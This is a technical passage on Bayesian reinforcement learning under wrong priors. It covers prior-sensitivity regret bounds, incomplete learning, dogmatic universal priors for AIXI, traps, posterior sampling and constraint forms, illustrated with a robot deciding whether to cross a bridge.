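The theorem is informative only for short learning periods, because its bound grows with the square of H, while the agent can lose at most HB. H must be below 1/(2 × TV), which is 50 when the distance is 0.01.

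| Decisions H | Sensitivity bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 |

With ten decisions, the wrong prior loses the agent at most a fifth of the reward at stake. With 100, the bound is twice the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. The additive bound is still useful there because it limits the extra regret to 100 × 0.01 = 1 on top of the agent's Bayesian regret under its own prior.

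A distance of 0.01 is also smaller than it may seem. Adding a single pseudo-count to the robot's prior, from Beta(1, 19) to Beta(1, 20), moves it a distance of about 0.019, and the sensitivity bound then becomes uninformative at 27 trips. The distance between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(40, 40) is about 0.73, which is too large for the theorem to be useful even for one trip.

### Why the bound has a square in it

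The proof compares two agents in the same environment, one with prior β and one with prior β₀.

1. Suppose both agents have seen the same history. Each samples a model from its posterior and takes the best action for that model. One can pair the samples so that they differ with a probability equal to the distance between the posteriors. The agents therefore choose different actions with at most this probability.
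2. On average over the histories that the agent with the correct prior produces, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2 × TV(β, β₀). The reason is that once the environment is fixed, the probability of a history does not depend on the prior. The joint distributions of environment and history are therefore exactly as far apart as the priors. The factor of 2 appears because the two priors also predict different histories.
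3. Adding this up over H steps, the two agents' histories differ with probability at most 2H × TV(β, β₀).
4. If they do differ, the agent loses at most B on each of the H steps. Multiplying this by the probability gives the theorem.

The second step is true only on average. In the example of the bridge that always holds or always fails, a prior weight of 0.01 on "always holds" becomes 1 after one successful crossing, so a single observation can move two posteriors far apart. But such observations are rare if the priors are close.

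The fourth step is the most pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent never recovers from its first different action. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which the probability in the third step is accurate to within a constant factor. One action earns 1/2 on average and another earns 0, and the correct prior gives this probability 1. The wrong prior gives probability ε to the second action always earning 1. An agent with the wrong prior tries the second action with probability ε at each step, so over H steps it behaves differently from an agent with the correct prior with probability about Hε.

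The agent loses little reward in this example, however. Its first try earns nothing, which rules out the mistaken possibility, so it loses 1/2 at most once. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.32, while the theorem's bound is 100.

### A case where the loss does grow with the square

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem, which they call "rather contrived", to show that the square is sometimes necessary. One of its N ordinary actions earns almost 1, and the others earn almost nothing. An extra action earns exactly 1 with probability ε. Otherwise it earns very little, but the amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one.

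At each step, an agent with the correct prior tries the extra action with probability about ε, because it might be the best action. It usually isn't, but after trying it the agent knows which action is good and earns almost 1 on every remaining step. The wrong prior rules out a reward of 1 for the extra action, so an agent with that prior never tries it and has to guess among the N ordinary actions. The agent with the correct prior therefore gains an advantage of about εH²/2, which is ε times the number of remaining steps, summed over all steps.

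The precise statement is that for any η between 0 and 1/4 there are two priors at distance ε, with average rewards between 0 and 1, for which the loss is at least

(1/2 − η) ε H²

This requires H to be at least c₀/η, ε to be at most η/(c₀H), and the number of actions to be H times c₀/η, rounded up, where c₀ is a constant of at least 1. For small η, the lower bound is about a quarter of the upper bound.

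These conditions keep the proved loss below H/8, so the loss grows quadratically only while it is a modest part of the available reward. There are also more actions than steps, so even the agent with the correct prior rarely finds the good action, and its regret is close to H. The example therefore does not contradict the additive bound, which is also large here because it includes the agent's own Bayesian regret.

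The theorem also covers agents that draw n models from the posterior before each decision. The upper bound is then n times as large, and the lower bound grows in proportion to n for agents that choose the action with the highest sampled reward. The theorem does not cover every Bayesian algorithm, because a tiny change in the prior can make some of them behave very differently. For example, a robot that plans with the posterior mean crosses the bridge if its prior mean failure rate is 0.399, but takes the road on every trip if that rate is 0.401.

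### From bandits to MDPs and hidden states

The proof relies on very little that is specific to bandits. It requires that the environment's response to an action not depend on the agent's prior, and that the agent's choices depend only on what it has observed. In an appendix, Simchowitz and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to partially observed decision processes, where the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. A robot's camera might show that a bridge is standing but not that its cables are rusty. These processes include MDPs, in which the agent observes the state itself.

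The bound is still 2H² × TV(β, β₀) × B for an agent that draws one sample per decision, but B is now the width of a range that contains the expected reward at every step, regardless of history. The theorem holds even if one wrong action leaves a cart in a ditch for all remaining steps, because the proof assumes the largest possible loss once the agents with the wrong and correct priors first act differently. If rewards have no lower limit, as in some control problems, the agent with the wrong prior may reach states far worse than any the other agent visits. The bound then depends on how bad the rewards become under the wrong-prior agent's policy.

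PSRL keeps one sampled model for a whole episode, so we can treat its choice of policy as a single decision. With K episodes, the bound becomes 2K² × TV(β, β₀) × the range of an episode's total reward. For ten episodes of ten steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a TV distance of 0.01, the bound is 20, and the largest possible regret is 100. Counting all 100 steps as separate decisions would give a bound of 200.

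### Losses that more experience does not reduce

A wrong prior can stop an agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Cai and colleagues note that this risk comes with one of the main benefits of an informative prior. If the prior is correct and gives an action less than a 1/T probability of being the best, posterior sampling tries that action less than once on average over T steps. This saves a lot of exploration when there are many poor actions, but the agent may never try a good action if the prior wrongly gives it such a low probability.

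In one example, the prior is wrong only by a term of order log T, yet the average regret per step does not fall as T grows. The same happens with the bridge that always holds or always fails if the robot's prior becomes more extreme as the number of trips increases. The table shows the average regret per trip when the bridge always holds.

| Trips T | Prior weight on "always holds" | Average regret per trip |
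|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.251 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1/T² = 0.0001 | 0.398 |
| 10,000 | 1/T² = 0.00000001 | 0.400 |

If the prior puts a fixed weight of 0.01 on the bridge holding, the robot eventually crosses, and the loss from the delay becomes negligible over many trips. If the weight is 1/T², the robot almost never crosses within T trips. When half of all bridges hold, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and this second prior is about log T − log 2, which is only 3.9 for 100 trips and 8.5 for 10,000.

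This also explains an apparent contradiction between results. For bandits, Thompson sampling with certain priors that rule nothing out has an average regret that falls to zero in any given environment. In these results, the environment and the prior stay fixed as the number of steps grows. In the pessimistic results, the hardest case can change with the number of steps, so the prior can give the truth less and less weight. The pessimistic results are the relevant ones for an agent with a limited number of trips if its prior is firm enough.

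For bandits with two actions and a finite list of candidate models, Cai and colleagues cite a regret bound by Liu and Li (2016) that grows as √(T/w), where w is the prior weight on the true model. Reducing w from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 10, whereas the change-of-measure argument would multiply a bound of order √T by 100.

### Misleading data from an earlier task

An agent may start with real observations from a similar environment instead of pseudo-counts. In *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when such data are misleading. Their algorithm is not Bayesian, and their "prior samples" are rewards from an earlier task, such as crop yields from a different field.

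For each action, the designer gives the algorithm a margin, which is an upper limit on how much that action's average reward may differ between the two tasks. At each step, the algorithm computes the highest average reward still plausible for each action given the new data and the earlier data, with the margin added to the earlier average. It then takes the action with the highest value.

The main risk is that the earlier data make the best action look too poor. In one simulation, four actions had true average rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, and the margin was 0.05 for each. The algorithm received 500 earlier rewards per action and then made 100,000 choices. Prevost and colleagues changed only the earlier average for the best action:

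| Earlier average | With margin | Position | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | above the best action's true average, 0.6 | logarithmic, with the best constant |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | between the two best actions, 0.5 and 0.6 | logarithmic, with a weaker guarantee |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | below the second-best action, 0.5 | linear |

In the middle case, the algorithm still did better than one that ignored the earlier data, because those data also helped it rule out the second-best action. In the last case, it took the second-best action at almost every step, losing 0.1 each time. The plausible value of the best action rises so slowly that the number of steps needed to overcome the earlier data grows exponentially with the number of misleading samples.

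Firm priors have a similar effect on posterior sampling. The robot has about a 4% chance of crossing the bridge on its first trip under Beta(40, 40), but only about a six in a billion chance under Beta(400, 400).

The damage was much smaller when the earlier data came from another learning algorithm that had made 2,000 choices. That algorithm had seldom taken the action that looked poor in the earlier task, so the data contained few misleading samples of it. Prevost and colleagues also show that the margin is essential, because an algorithm that must keep its regret logarithmic however much the tasks differ cannot use the earlier data to improve on the best rate possible without that data.

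### Experiments with misleading priors

A wrong prior may add the most regret for the exploration methods that gain most from a good one. Kawaguchi and Araya-López tested this on the five-state chain, where the best policy earns a reward of about 367.7 in 1,000 steps. They first used a very weak uniform prior, with 0.02 pseudo-counts for each next state, and chose the best parameter for each method. POT earned 347.5 on average over 100,000 runs, BOLT 345.7, BEB 342.3 and VBRB 326.4.

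They then made the uniform prior stronger. This prior is misleading because it treats all five states as equally likely, while an action in the chain can lead to only two of them. The ranking reversed, and VBRB now performed best and POT worst.

Kawaguchi and Araya-López attribute the reversal to differences in how much the methods explore. POT explores least, while VBRB explores more than a correct prior would justify, which protects it when the prior is wrong.

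The experiment covers a single small problem in which, as the paper acknowledges, excessive exploration loses little reward. VBRB's advantage under a bad prior could be smaller in problems where exploration loses more.

An error in the prior's correlations between rewards can matter as much as an error in its average rewards. Simchowitz and colleagues compared agents that estimated the prior from earlier tasks. Each task was a ten-step bandit with six actions in two groups of three, and rewards were strongly correlated within each group. An agent that estimated only the average rewards and assumed the actions were independent levelled off at a much lower reward than one that also estimated the correlations.

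The choice of algorithm can matter even more than the prior. In another of their experiments, a few actions earned little but revealed which of 16 possible tasks the agent faced. Thompson sampling never took them, whether its prior was right or wrong. An agent that had the correct prior and looked one step ahead did take them, and earned much more than any version of Thompson sampling.

Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2021), in *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits*, tested how sensitive PSRL is to its prior in Markovian bandits, where each action advances one of several independent random processes while the others stay where they are. The test used three processes with four states each and 3,000 episodes averaging about 100 steps. They drew 16 random environments and ran each algorithm five times in each, both with a correct prior and with a wrong one.

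Only the prior over rewards was wrong. The rewards were always 0 or 1, but the agent assumed they followed a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The Dirichlet prior over the transition probabilities was correct in every run, so the experiment does not measure how much regret a wrong prior over the dynamics adds.

A version of PSRL that used the independence of the processes did better with the correct reward prior, but was fairly robust to the wrong one. Ordinary PSRL seemed more sensitive to the prior, probably because it treats the problem as one MDP with 64 combined states, so it has less data about each unknown quantity and the prior influences it for longer. Some runs had far more regret than the average, especially with the wrong prior.

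### Guarantees for a fixed environment

A designer who does not trust the prior may prefer a regret bound that holds for each environment separately. The posterior-sampling identity holds only on average over the prior, so it cannot provide one. The usual solution is to change the algorithm so that it almost always overestimates the reward it can achieve. If the value the agent plans with is at least the true optimal value, its regret is at most the difference between the planned value and the reward it receives, and this difference shrinks as the agent collects data.

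Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, make three changes to PSRL. Their algorithm, OPSRL,

- divides all the counts by a number κ, which widens the posterior,
- draws J samples of the transition probabilities for each state-action pair and step, and plans with the most favourable one, and
- starts with n₀ imaginary transitions from every pair to an invented state where the reward is higher than any real reward.

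In any fixed MDP with known rewards and K episodes of H steps, its regret is then of order

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors. The transition probabilities may differ between steps, and the leading term matches the best possible rate. The designer's beliefs about the dynamics play no part in this guarantee, because the algorithm prescribes its own prior.

The settings in the theorem are extremely conservative. With five states, two actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, κ is about 92, so 1,000 real transitions count as only 11. J is 212, and n₀ is more than 14,000. The agent can try a state-action pair at a given step at most once per episode, so the imaginary transitions would outnumber the real ones throughout the 10,000 episodes.

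Tiapkin and colleagues also compare OPSRL with earlier randomised algorithms. The bounds in the table omit constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, and all allow transition probabilities to differ between steps. RLSVI, a related method, adds random noise to the estimated values instead of sampling a transition model.

| Algorithm | Main change | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Jia, 2017 | about S samples from a widened posterior, and bonuses for rarely tried pairs | H²S√(AK) |
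| RLSVI, analysed by Russo, 2019 | normally distributed noise | H²S√(SAK) |
| RLSVI, modified by Xiong and colleagues, 2021 | noise scaled to the estimated variance | √(SAH³K) |
| OPSRL, 2022 | a logarithmic number of samples from a widened posterior | √(SAH³K) |

Agrawal and Jia announced a bound that was better by a factor of √S, but later found a mistake in the proof. On a grid with 100 states, OPSRL and ordinary PSRL performed similarly over 10,000 episodes, and both had less regret than RLSVI and an algorithm based on bonuses. The results are averages over only four runs.

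Less is known about PSRL without these changes. In 2022, Tiapkin and colleagues described a high-probability regret bound for it in a fixed MDP as an open question. Goo and Hong's 2026 theorem does not answer this question, because it bounds only regret averaged over the prior. The change-of-measure argument shows that with a prior over a finite list of models, PSRL's expected regret in each model grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, but it gives no such bound for a Dirichlet prior.

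## When does experience fail to correct a wrong prior?

A Bayes-optimal robot with a Beta(40, 40) prior on the bridge's failure rate p never crosses, even with 100 trips to make. A first crossing would cost it 0.1 in expected reward, and even knowing p exactly for the other 99 trips would be worth less than that:

99 × E[ max(0, 0.4 − p) ] = 99 × 0.00076 ≈ 0.08

The robot's belief therefore never changes. If the true failure rate is 0.05, it loses 0.35 on each trip, or 35 in total.

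With posterior sampling, the robot crosses with probability 0.036 on each trip until its first crossing, which comes on about the 28th trip on average. If the bridge holds, the probability of crossing on the next trip rises only to 0.044. The robot would learn to use the bridge with enough trips, but over 100 trips it still loses more than 30 on average.

Experience tends to correct a prior that is too optimistic about an action, because the agent takes the action and sees the results, whereas a prior that is too pessimistic keeps the agent from trying it. Suppose the prior on the failure rate is Beta(1, 19) and the true rate is 0.95. A robot that plans with the posterior mean crosses at once, fails repeatedly, and switches to the road after about 13 crossings, having lost about 7.

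### Incomplete learning

A more patient robot has more reason to cross. If about 130 trips remained after the first crossing, perfect information would be worth 0.1, and the argument above would no longer rule out crossing. But patience doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the truth, even if its prior is weak.

Suppose the robot makes infinitely many trips, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per trip, and starts from Beta(1, 1). It tries the bridge once despite an expected loss of 0.1, because if the bridge holds, the robot can expect to gain at least 0.6 in discounted reward by using it from then on. If the bridge fails, a second crossing would lose 0.27 in expected reward, while even knowing the exact failure rate would add at most 0.19, so the robot takes the road forever. With a true failure rate of 0.05, one robot in twenty abandons the bridge after its first trip.

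Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how customers will respond. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe how later economists extended this result to more general sets of prices, and give an example in which learning stops completely.

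In their example, the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price can't show which is correct. If the seller gives the second formula a weight of 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer, the best price is 1, and the weight stays at 2/3 forever. The seller earns an average of 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.544 under the first formula and 0.533 under the second. This can happen even when the prior is correct. If two thirds of all markets followed the second formula, each seller would still never find out which market it was in.

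A small change to the policy can prevent this. Harrison and colleagues prove that if the seller avoids prices at which the two formulas give nearly the same probability, the seller's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. For two modified versions of the short-sighted policy, the total expected loss stays below a constant no matter how many customers arrive.

Whether an optimal policy learns incompletely depends on discounting. The Gittins index rule is optimal for discounted bandits with independent actions, and Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins index rule always leads to incomplete learning.

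An agent that stops learning may still be doing the best it can on average under its prior. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) nevertheless calls the result "unsettling", because a seller may face only one market and care about revenue there, not average revenue across the markets it might have faced.

### The dogmatic prior

Such problems are a reason to consider a prior that rules nothing out. The prior used by AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, comes close. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, including environments that depend on the whole history. The usual version gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so this choice is part of the prior.

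Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some universal priors make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. Take any computable policy π, such as "always take the road", and any universal prior. Write ξ for the predictions that this prior gives when one averages over all its environments. Then construct an environment ν that works as follows:

- As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
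- As soon as the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

The new prior mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights may add up to less than one in this theory, and only their ratio matters here.) Since ξ′ still includes ξ, it gives positive weight to every environment that the original prior did. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. The relative weight of ν therefore stays at its initial value of 1/(1 + ε), however many steps the agent takes. With ε = 0.1, this weight is 0.91.

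The theorem is that for every computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one after every history h that is consistent with π and has V(h) > ε. Here V(h) is the expected discounted reward, under ξ, of continuing with π after h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The proof compares two values. Following π is worth at least V(h), because ν and ξ agree about it. Departing from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most

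ε / (1 + ε) < ε < V(h)

The agent departs from π only if it expects so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

A dogmatic prior can severely reduce performance. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit in a sequence, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. Such a prior can also keep the agent on any action with a positive expected reward in a bandit problem, or in any loop with a positive expected reward in an MDP. In the prediction task, only an agent that maximizes just the next reward is immune, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it.

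### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. The construction requires the agent to have a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new universal machine reads m random bits before it runs a program, then reverses the agent's action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Because the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the program receives a random action whatever the agent chooses. The agent's predictions therefore do not depend on its actions at any point in its lifetime.

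For the robot, this would be like believing that a new coin toss before every trip decides whether the button marked "road" sends it to the road or the bridge. It could learn nothing about the next toss from the earlier ones, so it would have no reason to prefer either button.

This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic one, because no program on the new machine is shorter than m bits and a designer would have to build a different machine for each lifetime. If the agent lives longer than the lifetime the machine was built for, the theorem no longer applies.

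### Prediction corrects the prior, action may not

These results are surprising because the choice of universal machine matters much less for prediction. The number of errors a universal prior makes in predicting a deterministic computable sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the machine changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. If the translator is 100 bits long, the bound rises by at most the same multiple of 100, however long the sequence is.

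A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its guess was right, and each mistake reduces the weight of the hypotheses behind it. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so although AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, in general it doesn't learn what rewards other actions would have produced. The agent with a dogmatic prior can predict the road perfectly forever and still be wrong about the bridge, because it never tries the bridge.

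*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for agents that interact with each other. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the truth some weight, but the agents' behaviour is only guaranteed to converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent responds well to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

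Allowing only machines with short translations to and from a standard machine would not reliably exclude bad priors. For a dogmatic prior, running the standard machine on the bad one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 10 bits for ε = 0.001. The translation in the other direction must include a description of π, which is short if π is simple. Leike and Hutter consider both constructed machines unnatural, but point out that this kind of test moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

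### Traps

The dogmatic prior deters the agent from exploring by making it expect a possible trap, a state or loss from which it can never recover. In the Beta(40, 40) example, the loss from a first crossing is fixed at 0.1 while the value of information grows with the number of trips, so a patient enough robot might cross. If a crossing might end all later reward, the possible loss also grows with the number of trips, so greater patience no longer makes the robot more willing to cross.

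Traps can make every algorithm fail, including one with a correct prior. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an example from Hutter with two environments. In one, going left on the first step leads to heaven (the best possible outcome forever) and going right leads to hell (the worst). In the other, the directions are reversed. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in before it chooses.

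Suppose the prior gives the two environments weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and regret is scaled between 0 and 1. The best policy chooses the direction that is right in the more likely environment, and its Bayesian regret is 0.4. More steps or a discount factor closer to 1 do not reduce this regret, because the first step determines it.

A prior is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has Bayesian regret that goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The prior above is therefore unlearnable. A class of environments is learnable if a single such family has regret that goes to zero in every environment in the class.

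A prior can be learnable even when there are traps, but the agent needs a safe way to find out where they are before it makes an irreversible choice. If the agent could first read a sign showing where hell was, it would lose one step and then choose correctly, and that loss becomes negligible as the discount factor approaches 1.

If a countable class of environments is learnable, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it under any prior that gives every environment positive weight. This is because some family of policies has a Bayesian regret that goes to zero, the Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well, and the regret in an environment with weight w is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls such a prior "non-dogmatic". Leike and Hutter use the term differently. Their dogmatic prior also gives every environment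 positive weight, but it causes permanent errors because the class of all computable environments contains traps and is not learnable.

The result is also consistent with incomplete learning, because it concerns a sequence of increasingly patient agents, while the robot that abandoned the bridge after one failure had a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

### Posterior sampling and recoverable mistakes

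Posterior sampling can overcome a dogmatic prior because it occasionally acts on hypotheses that the agent considers unlikely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for any countable class of environments. The agent acts on each sampled environment for one effective horizon, a period that contains nearly all of the remaining discount weight.

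"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that for every environment in the class with positive prior weight, the expected difference between the optimal value and the Thompson sampling agent's value goes to zero. The result doesn't require the environment to be drawn from the prior. The agent keeps returning to every hypothesis that retains some weight and follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis, so a hypothesis can keep its weight only if it correctly predicts what happens under its own best policy. A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior never tests hypotheses this way.

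The convergence has no known rate, and it still holds if the agent keeps making mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a better path may open at some unknown time, so the agent has to keep checking it however long it has been closed, and loses some reward each time.

The guarantee is relative to the best policy from the agent's current situation. In a trap, all actions are equally bad, so every policy is optimal and the agent still meets the guarantee. An agent that is optimal in this sense even has to explore traps, because they might contain hidden rewards.

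A bound on regret therefore needs a further condition. Write h_t for the history up to time t, and V*(h_t) for the value of acting optimally from then on. An environment is recoverable if

sup over π of | E[V*(h_t) under the optimal policy] − E[V*(h_t) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞

In a recoverable environment, an agent that follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the optimal one can still get almost as much reward from then on as an agent that never made a mistake. If the discount function also meets some mild conditions, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero.

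With ordinary geometric discounting, recoverability is a very strong requirement. If the discount factor is 0.99 and undoing a mistake takes ten steps without reward, the agent loses about 10% of the remaining value, however late it makes the mistake. If the discount function instead makes the effective horizon grow over time, the same ten steps take up a shrinking share of the remaining value. Every finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other is then recoverable.

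To see what the condition rules out, suppose instead that the bridge is either ordinary, with a known failure rate of 0.05, or a trap that strands the robot on its first crossing and ends all later reward. The robot assigns the trap a prior probability of 0.9. The table shows the expected regret over 100 trips.

| | Bridge is ordinary | Bridge is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 35 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 3.2 | 54.6 |

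The Bayes-optimal robot never crosses, because the expected reward from crossing is at most a tenth of what an ordinary bridge would give. With posterior sampling, the robot first crosses on its tenth trip on average. This is much better than never crossing if the bridge is ordinary, but if it is a trap, the robot loses the reward from almost all its remaining trips. The better choice of agent depends on whether the high prior weight on the trap is justified, which the robot cannot check safely.

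Forced exploration can overcome a bad prior, but it can be dangerous. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm adds periods in which the agent tries to gain as much information as possible. The agent's average value per step approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior. But Leike and Hutter note that the agent has to take exploratory actions even when it has learned that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) concludes that in general it is unclear how an agent should balance exploration against such risks.

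Even without traps, more exploration can increase regret. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one action always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Of the n other actions, one always gives 1 and the rest give 0. With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent always takes the first action and has a total regret of 0.1. Posterior sampling tries the other actions in search of the one that gives 1, and its regret is about 50.

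### How far this applies to ordinary priors

A designer is unlikely to write down a prior that predicts a penalty for every departure from one particular policy. Some common priors cannot even represent such a penalty as a permanent trap. If an independent Dirichlet prior gives every possible next state a positive parameter, then with probability one the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter name a similar class, ergodic MDPs, as an exception to their results. In these MDPs the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, and a Bayes-optimal agent converges to the best policy if its effective horizon grows without limit.

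Where traps do exist, however, such a Dirichlet prior is wrong in the opposite direction. With five possible next states and a parameter of 1 for each, the agent expects an 80% chance of leaving any unfamiliar state at the next step, even if that state is a ditch with no way out. The agent can only collect data about the ditch by entering it.

A more cautious designer might explicitly include the possibility of a trap in the prior, and even a moderate weight on it can stop exploration. In the example with the table, any weight above about 0.37 keeps the Bayes-optimal robot off the bridge, for any number of trips. This is reasonable if the danger is real. If it isn't, this prior resembles the dogmatic one, because trips along the road will never reduce that weight.

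Ordinary priors can also lead to permanent errors without any traps. In December 2026, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, proved this for agents that choose a number x from an interval and observe

y = α + βx + noise

The agent knows that the relationship is linear, and its Gaussian prior over α and β rules out no values. In one example, x is a change in a firm's advertising, y is its sales performance, and the payoff is y − x²/2. The best choice is x = β if β lies within the allowed interval.

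Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5. It then chooses x = 0.5 and expects y to average 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. The true average is also 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so nothing the firm observes at this setting contradicts its belief. The firm would have to vary x to discover the error.

A forward-looking firm does vary x, because it values information. Each observation adds to the precision of its estimate of β roughly in proportion to the squared distance between the current x and the average of earlier ones. But as the firm's beliefs settle, its choices settle too, and these distances shrink so quickly that their squares have a finite sum, so the firm never collects enough information to determine β.

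Kaji and colleagues prove that in this example the estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one, for any such prior and any fixed discount factor below 1. A firm that understood the theorem would know from the start that its optimal policy would never lead it to the true β. In the same model, any policy with a positive chance of learning β exactly is suboptimal for every such discount factor, except at parameter values that have probability zero. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), proves a similar result for policies that respond smoothly to the agent's beliefs, including ones that ignore the value of information.

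The theorem does not give the size of the error, but in simulations it was sometimes substantial. When the prior for β had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the median estimate after 1,000 periods was still 0.53, even though the true value of 1 was only one standard deviation from the prior mean. A firm that acts on this estimate earns about 1.39 per period on average, when it could earn 1.5. With a prior mean of 1.5 and the same standard deviation, the median estimate was 1.36. These firms were very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.6, so the error is probably smaller for agents that plan further ahead.

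The results assume that the agent learns only from its own choices in a stable environment. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, required experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion. For example, the robot with the Beta(40, 40) prior could correct its belief without crossing the bridge if it had records of other robots' crossings.

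## How can an agent keep a constraint while unsure of the dynamics?

The bridge's safety rule allows a crossing only if the failure rate p is at most 0.1, but the robot doesn't know p. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot must believe about p before it may cross.

### Four forms of the constraint

When the dynamics μ are unknown, a policy's expected cost C(π, μ) is also unknown, and a designer can compare it with the threshold d in four ways. The last column of the table gives the smallest b for which a Beta(1, b) prior on the bridge's failure rate lets the robot cross, with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

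| Form | Condition | Smallest b |
|---|---|---|
| On average over the posterior | E[C(π, μ)] ≤ d | 9 |
| With a set posterior probability | P(C(π, μ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ | 29 |
| By the average of the worst cases | CVaR_δ[C(π, μ)] ≤ d | 38 |
| For every model in a plausible set M | C(π, μ) ≤ d for all μ in M | 29 |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction δ of the posterior. For an uncertain cost X it is

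CVaR_δ[X] = min over y of { y + E[max(X − y, 0)] / δ }

The plausible set in the table contains all failure rates from 0 up to the value that has 95% of the probability below it. With a single unknown number, requiring the constraint to hold throughout this set is the same as requiring it to hold with 95% posterior probability. With many unknown transition probabilities, requiring it throughout the set is usually stricter, because the set typically has to contain the true values of all of them at once, even those that hardly affect the policy's cost.

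The forms also differ in how they treat a small chance of disaster. Suppose the robot is 96% sure that p is 0.05 and gives the remaining 4% to p = 1, where the bridge always fails. The average failure rate is 0.088 and the probability that p is at most 0.1 is 96%, so the first two forms allow a crossing. The third form forbids a crossing because the worst 5% of the posterior is mostly p = 1, which makes the CVaR 0.81. The fourth form depends on whether the designer counts p = 1 as plausible.

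### Permission has to come from the prior

Under a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability that p is at most 0.1 is 1 − 0.9ᵇ, which reaches 95% only when b is at least 29. A robot that starts from Beta(1, 1) would reach b = 29 after 28 crossings without a failure, but the rule forbids the first crossing, so the robot never crosses. To allow the first crossing, the prior must already include evidence from another source, such as an engineer's inspection or other robots' records.

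Whether a prior is good enough therefore depends on the form of the constraint. The robot with the Beta(1, 19) prior can cross if the constraint applies on average, since its expected failure rate is 0.05, but not if it has to be 95% sure that it meets the constraint, since it is only 86% sure.

A robot whose prior allows the first crossing may still soon have to stop. If the Beta(1, 29) robot's first crossing fails, its confidence that p is at most 0.1 drops to about 82%, and it has to stop for good. Its confidence stays above 95% after a first failure only if it has already made at least 16 successful crossings. With a true failure rate of 0.05, which satisfies the rule, about 56% of such robots fail at least once in their first 16 crossings and lose access to a bridge that is safe enough.

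### Risk estimates from Dirichlet counts

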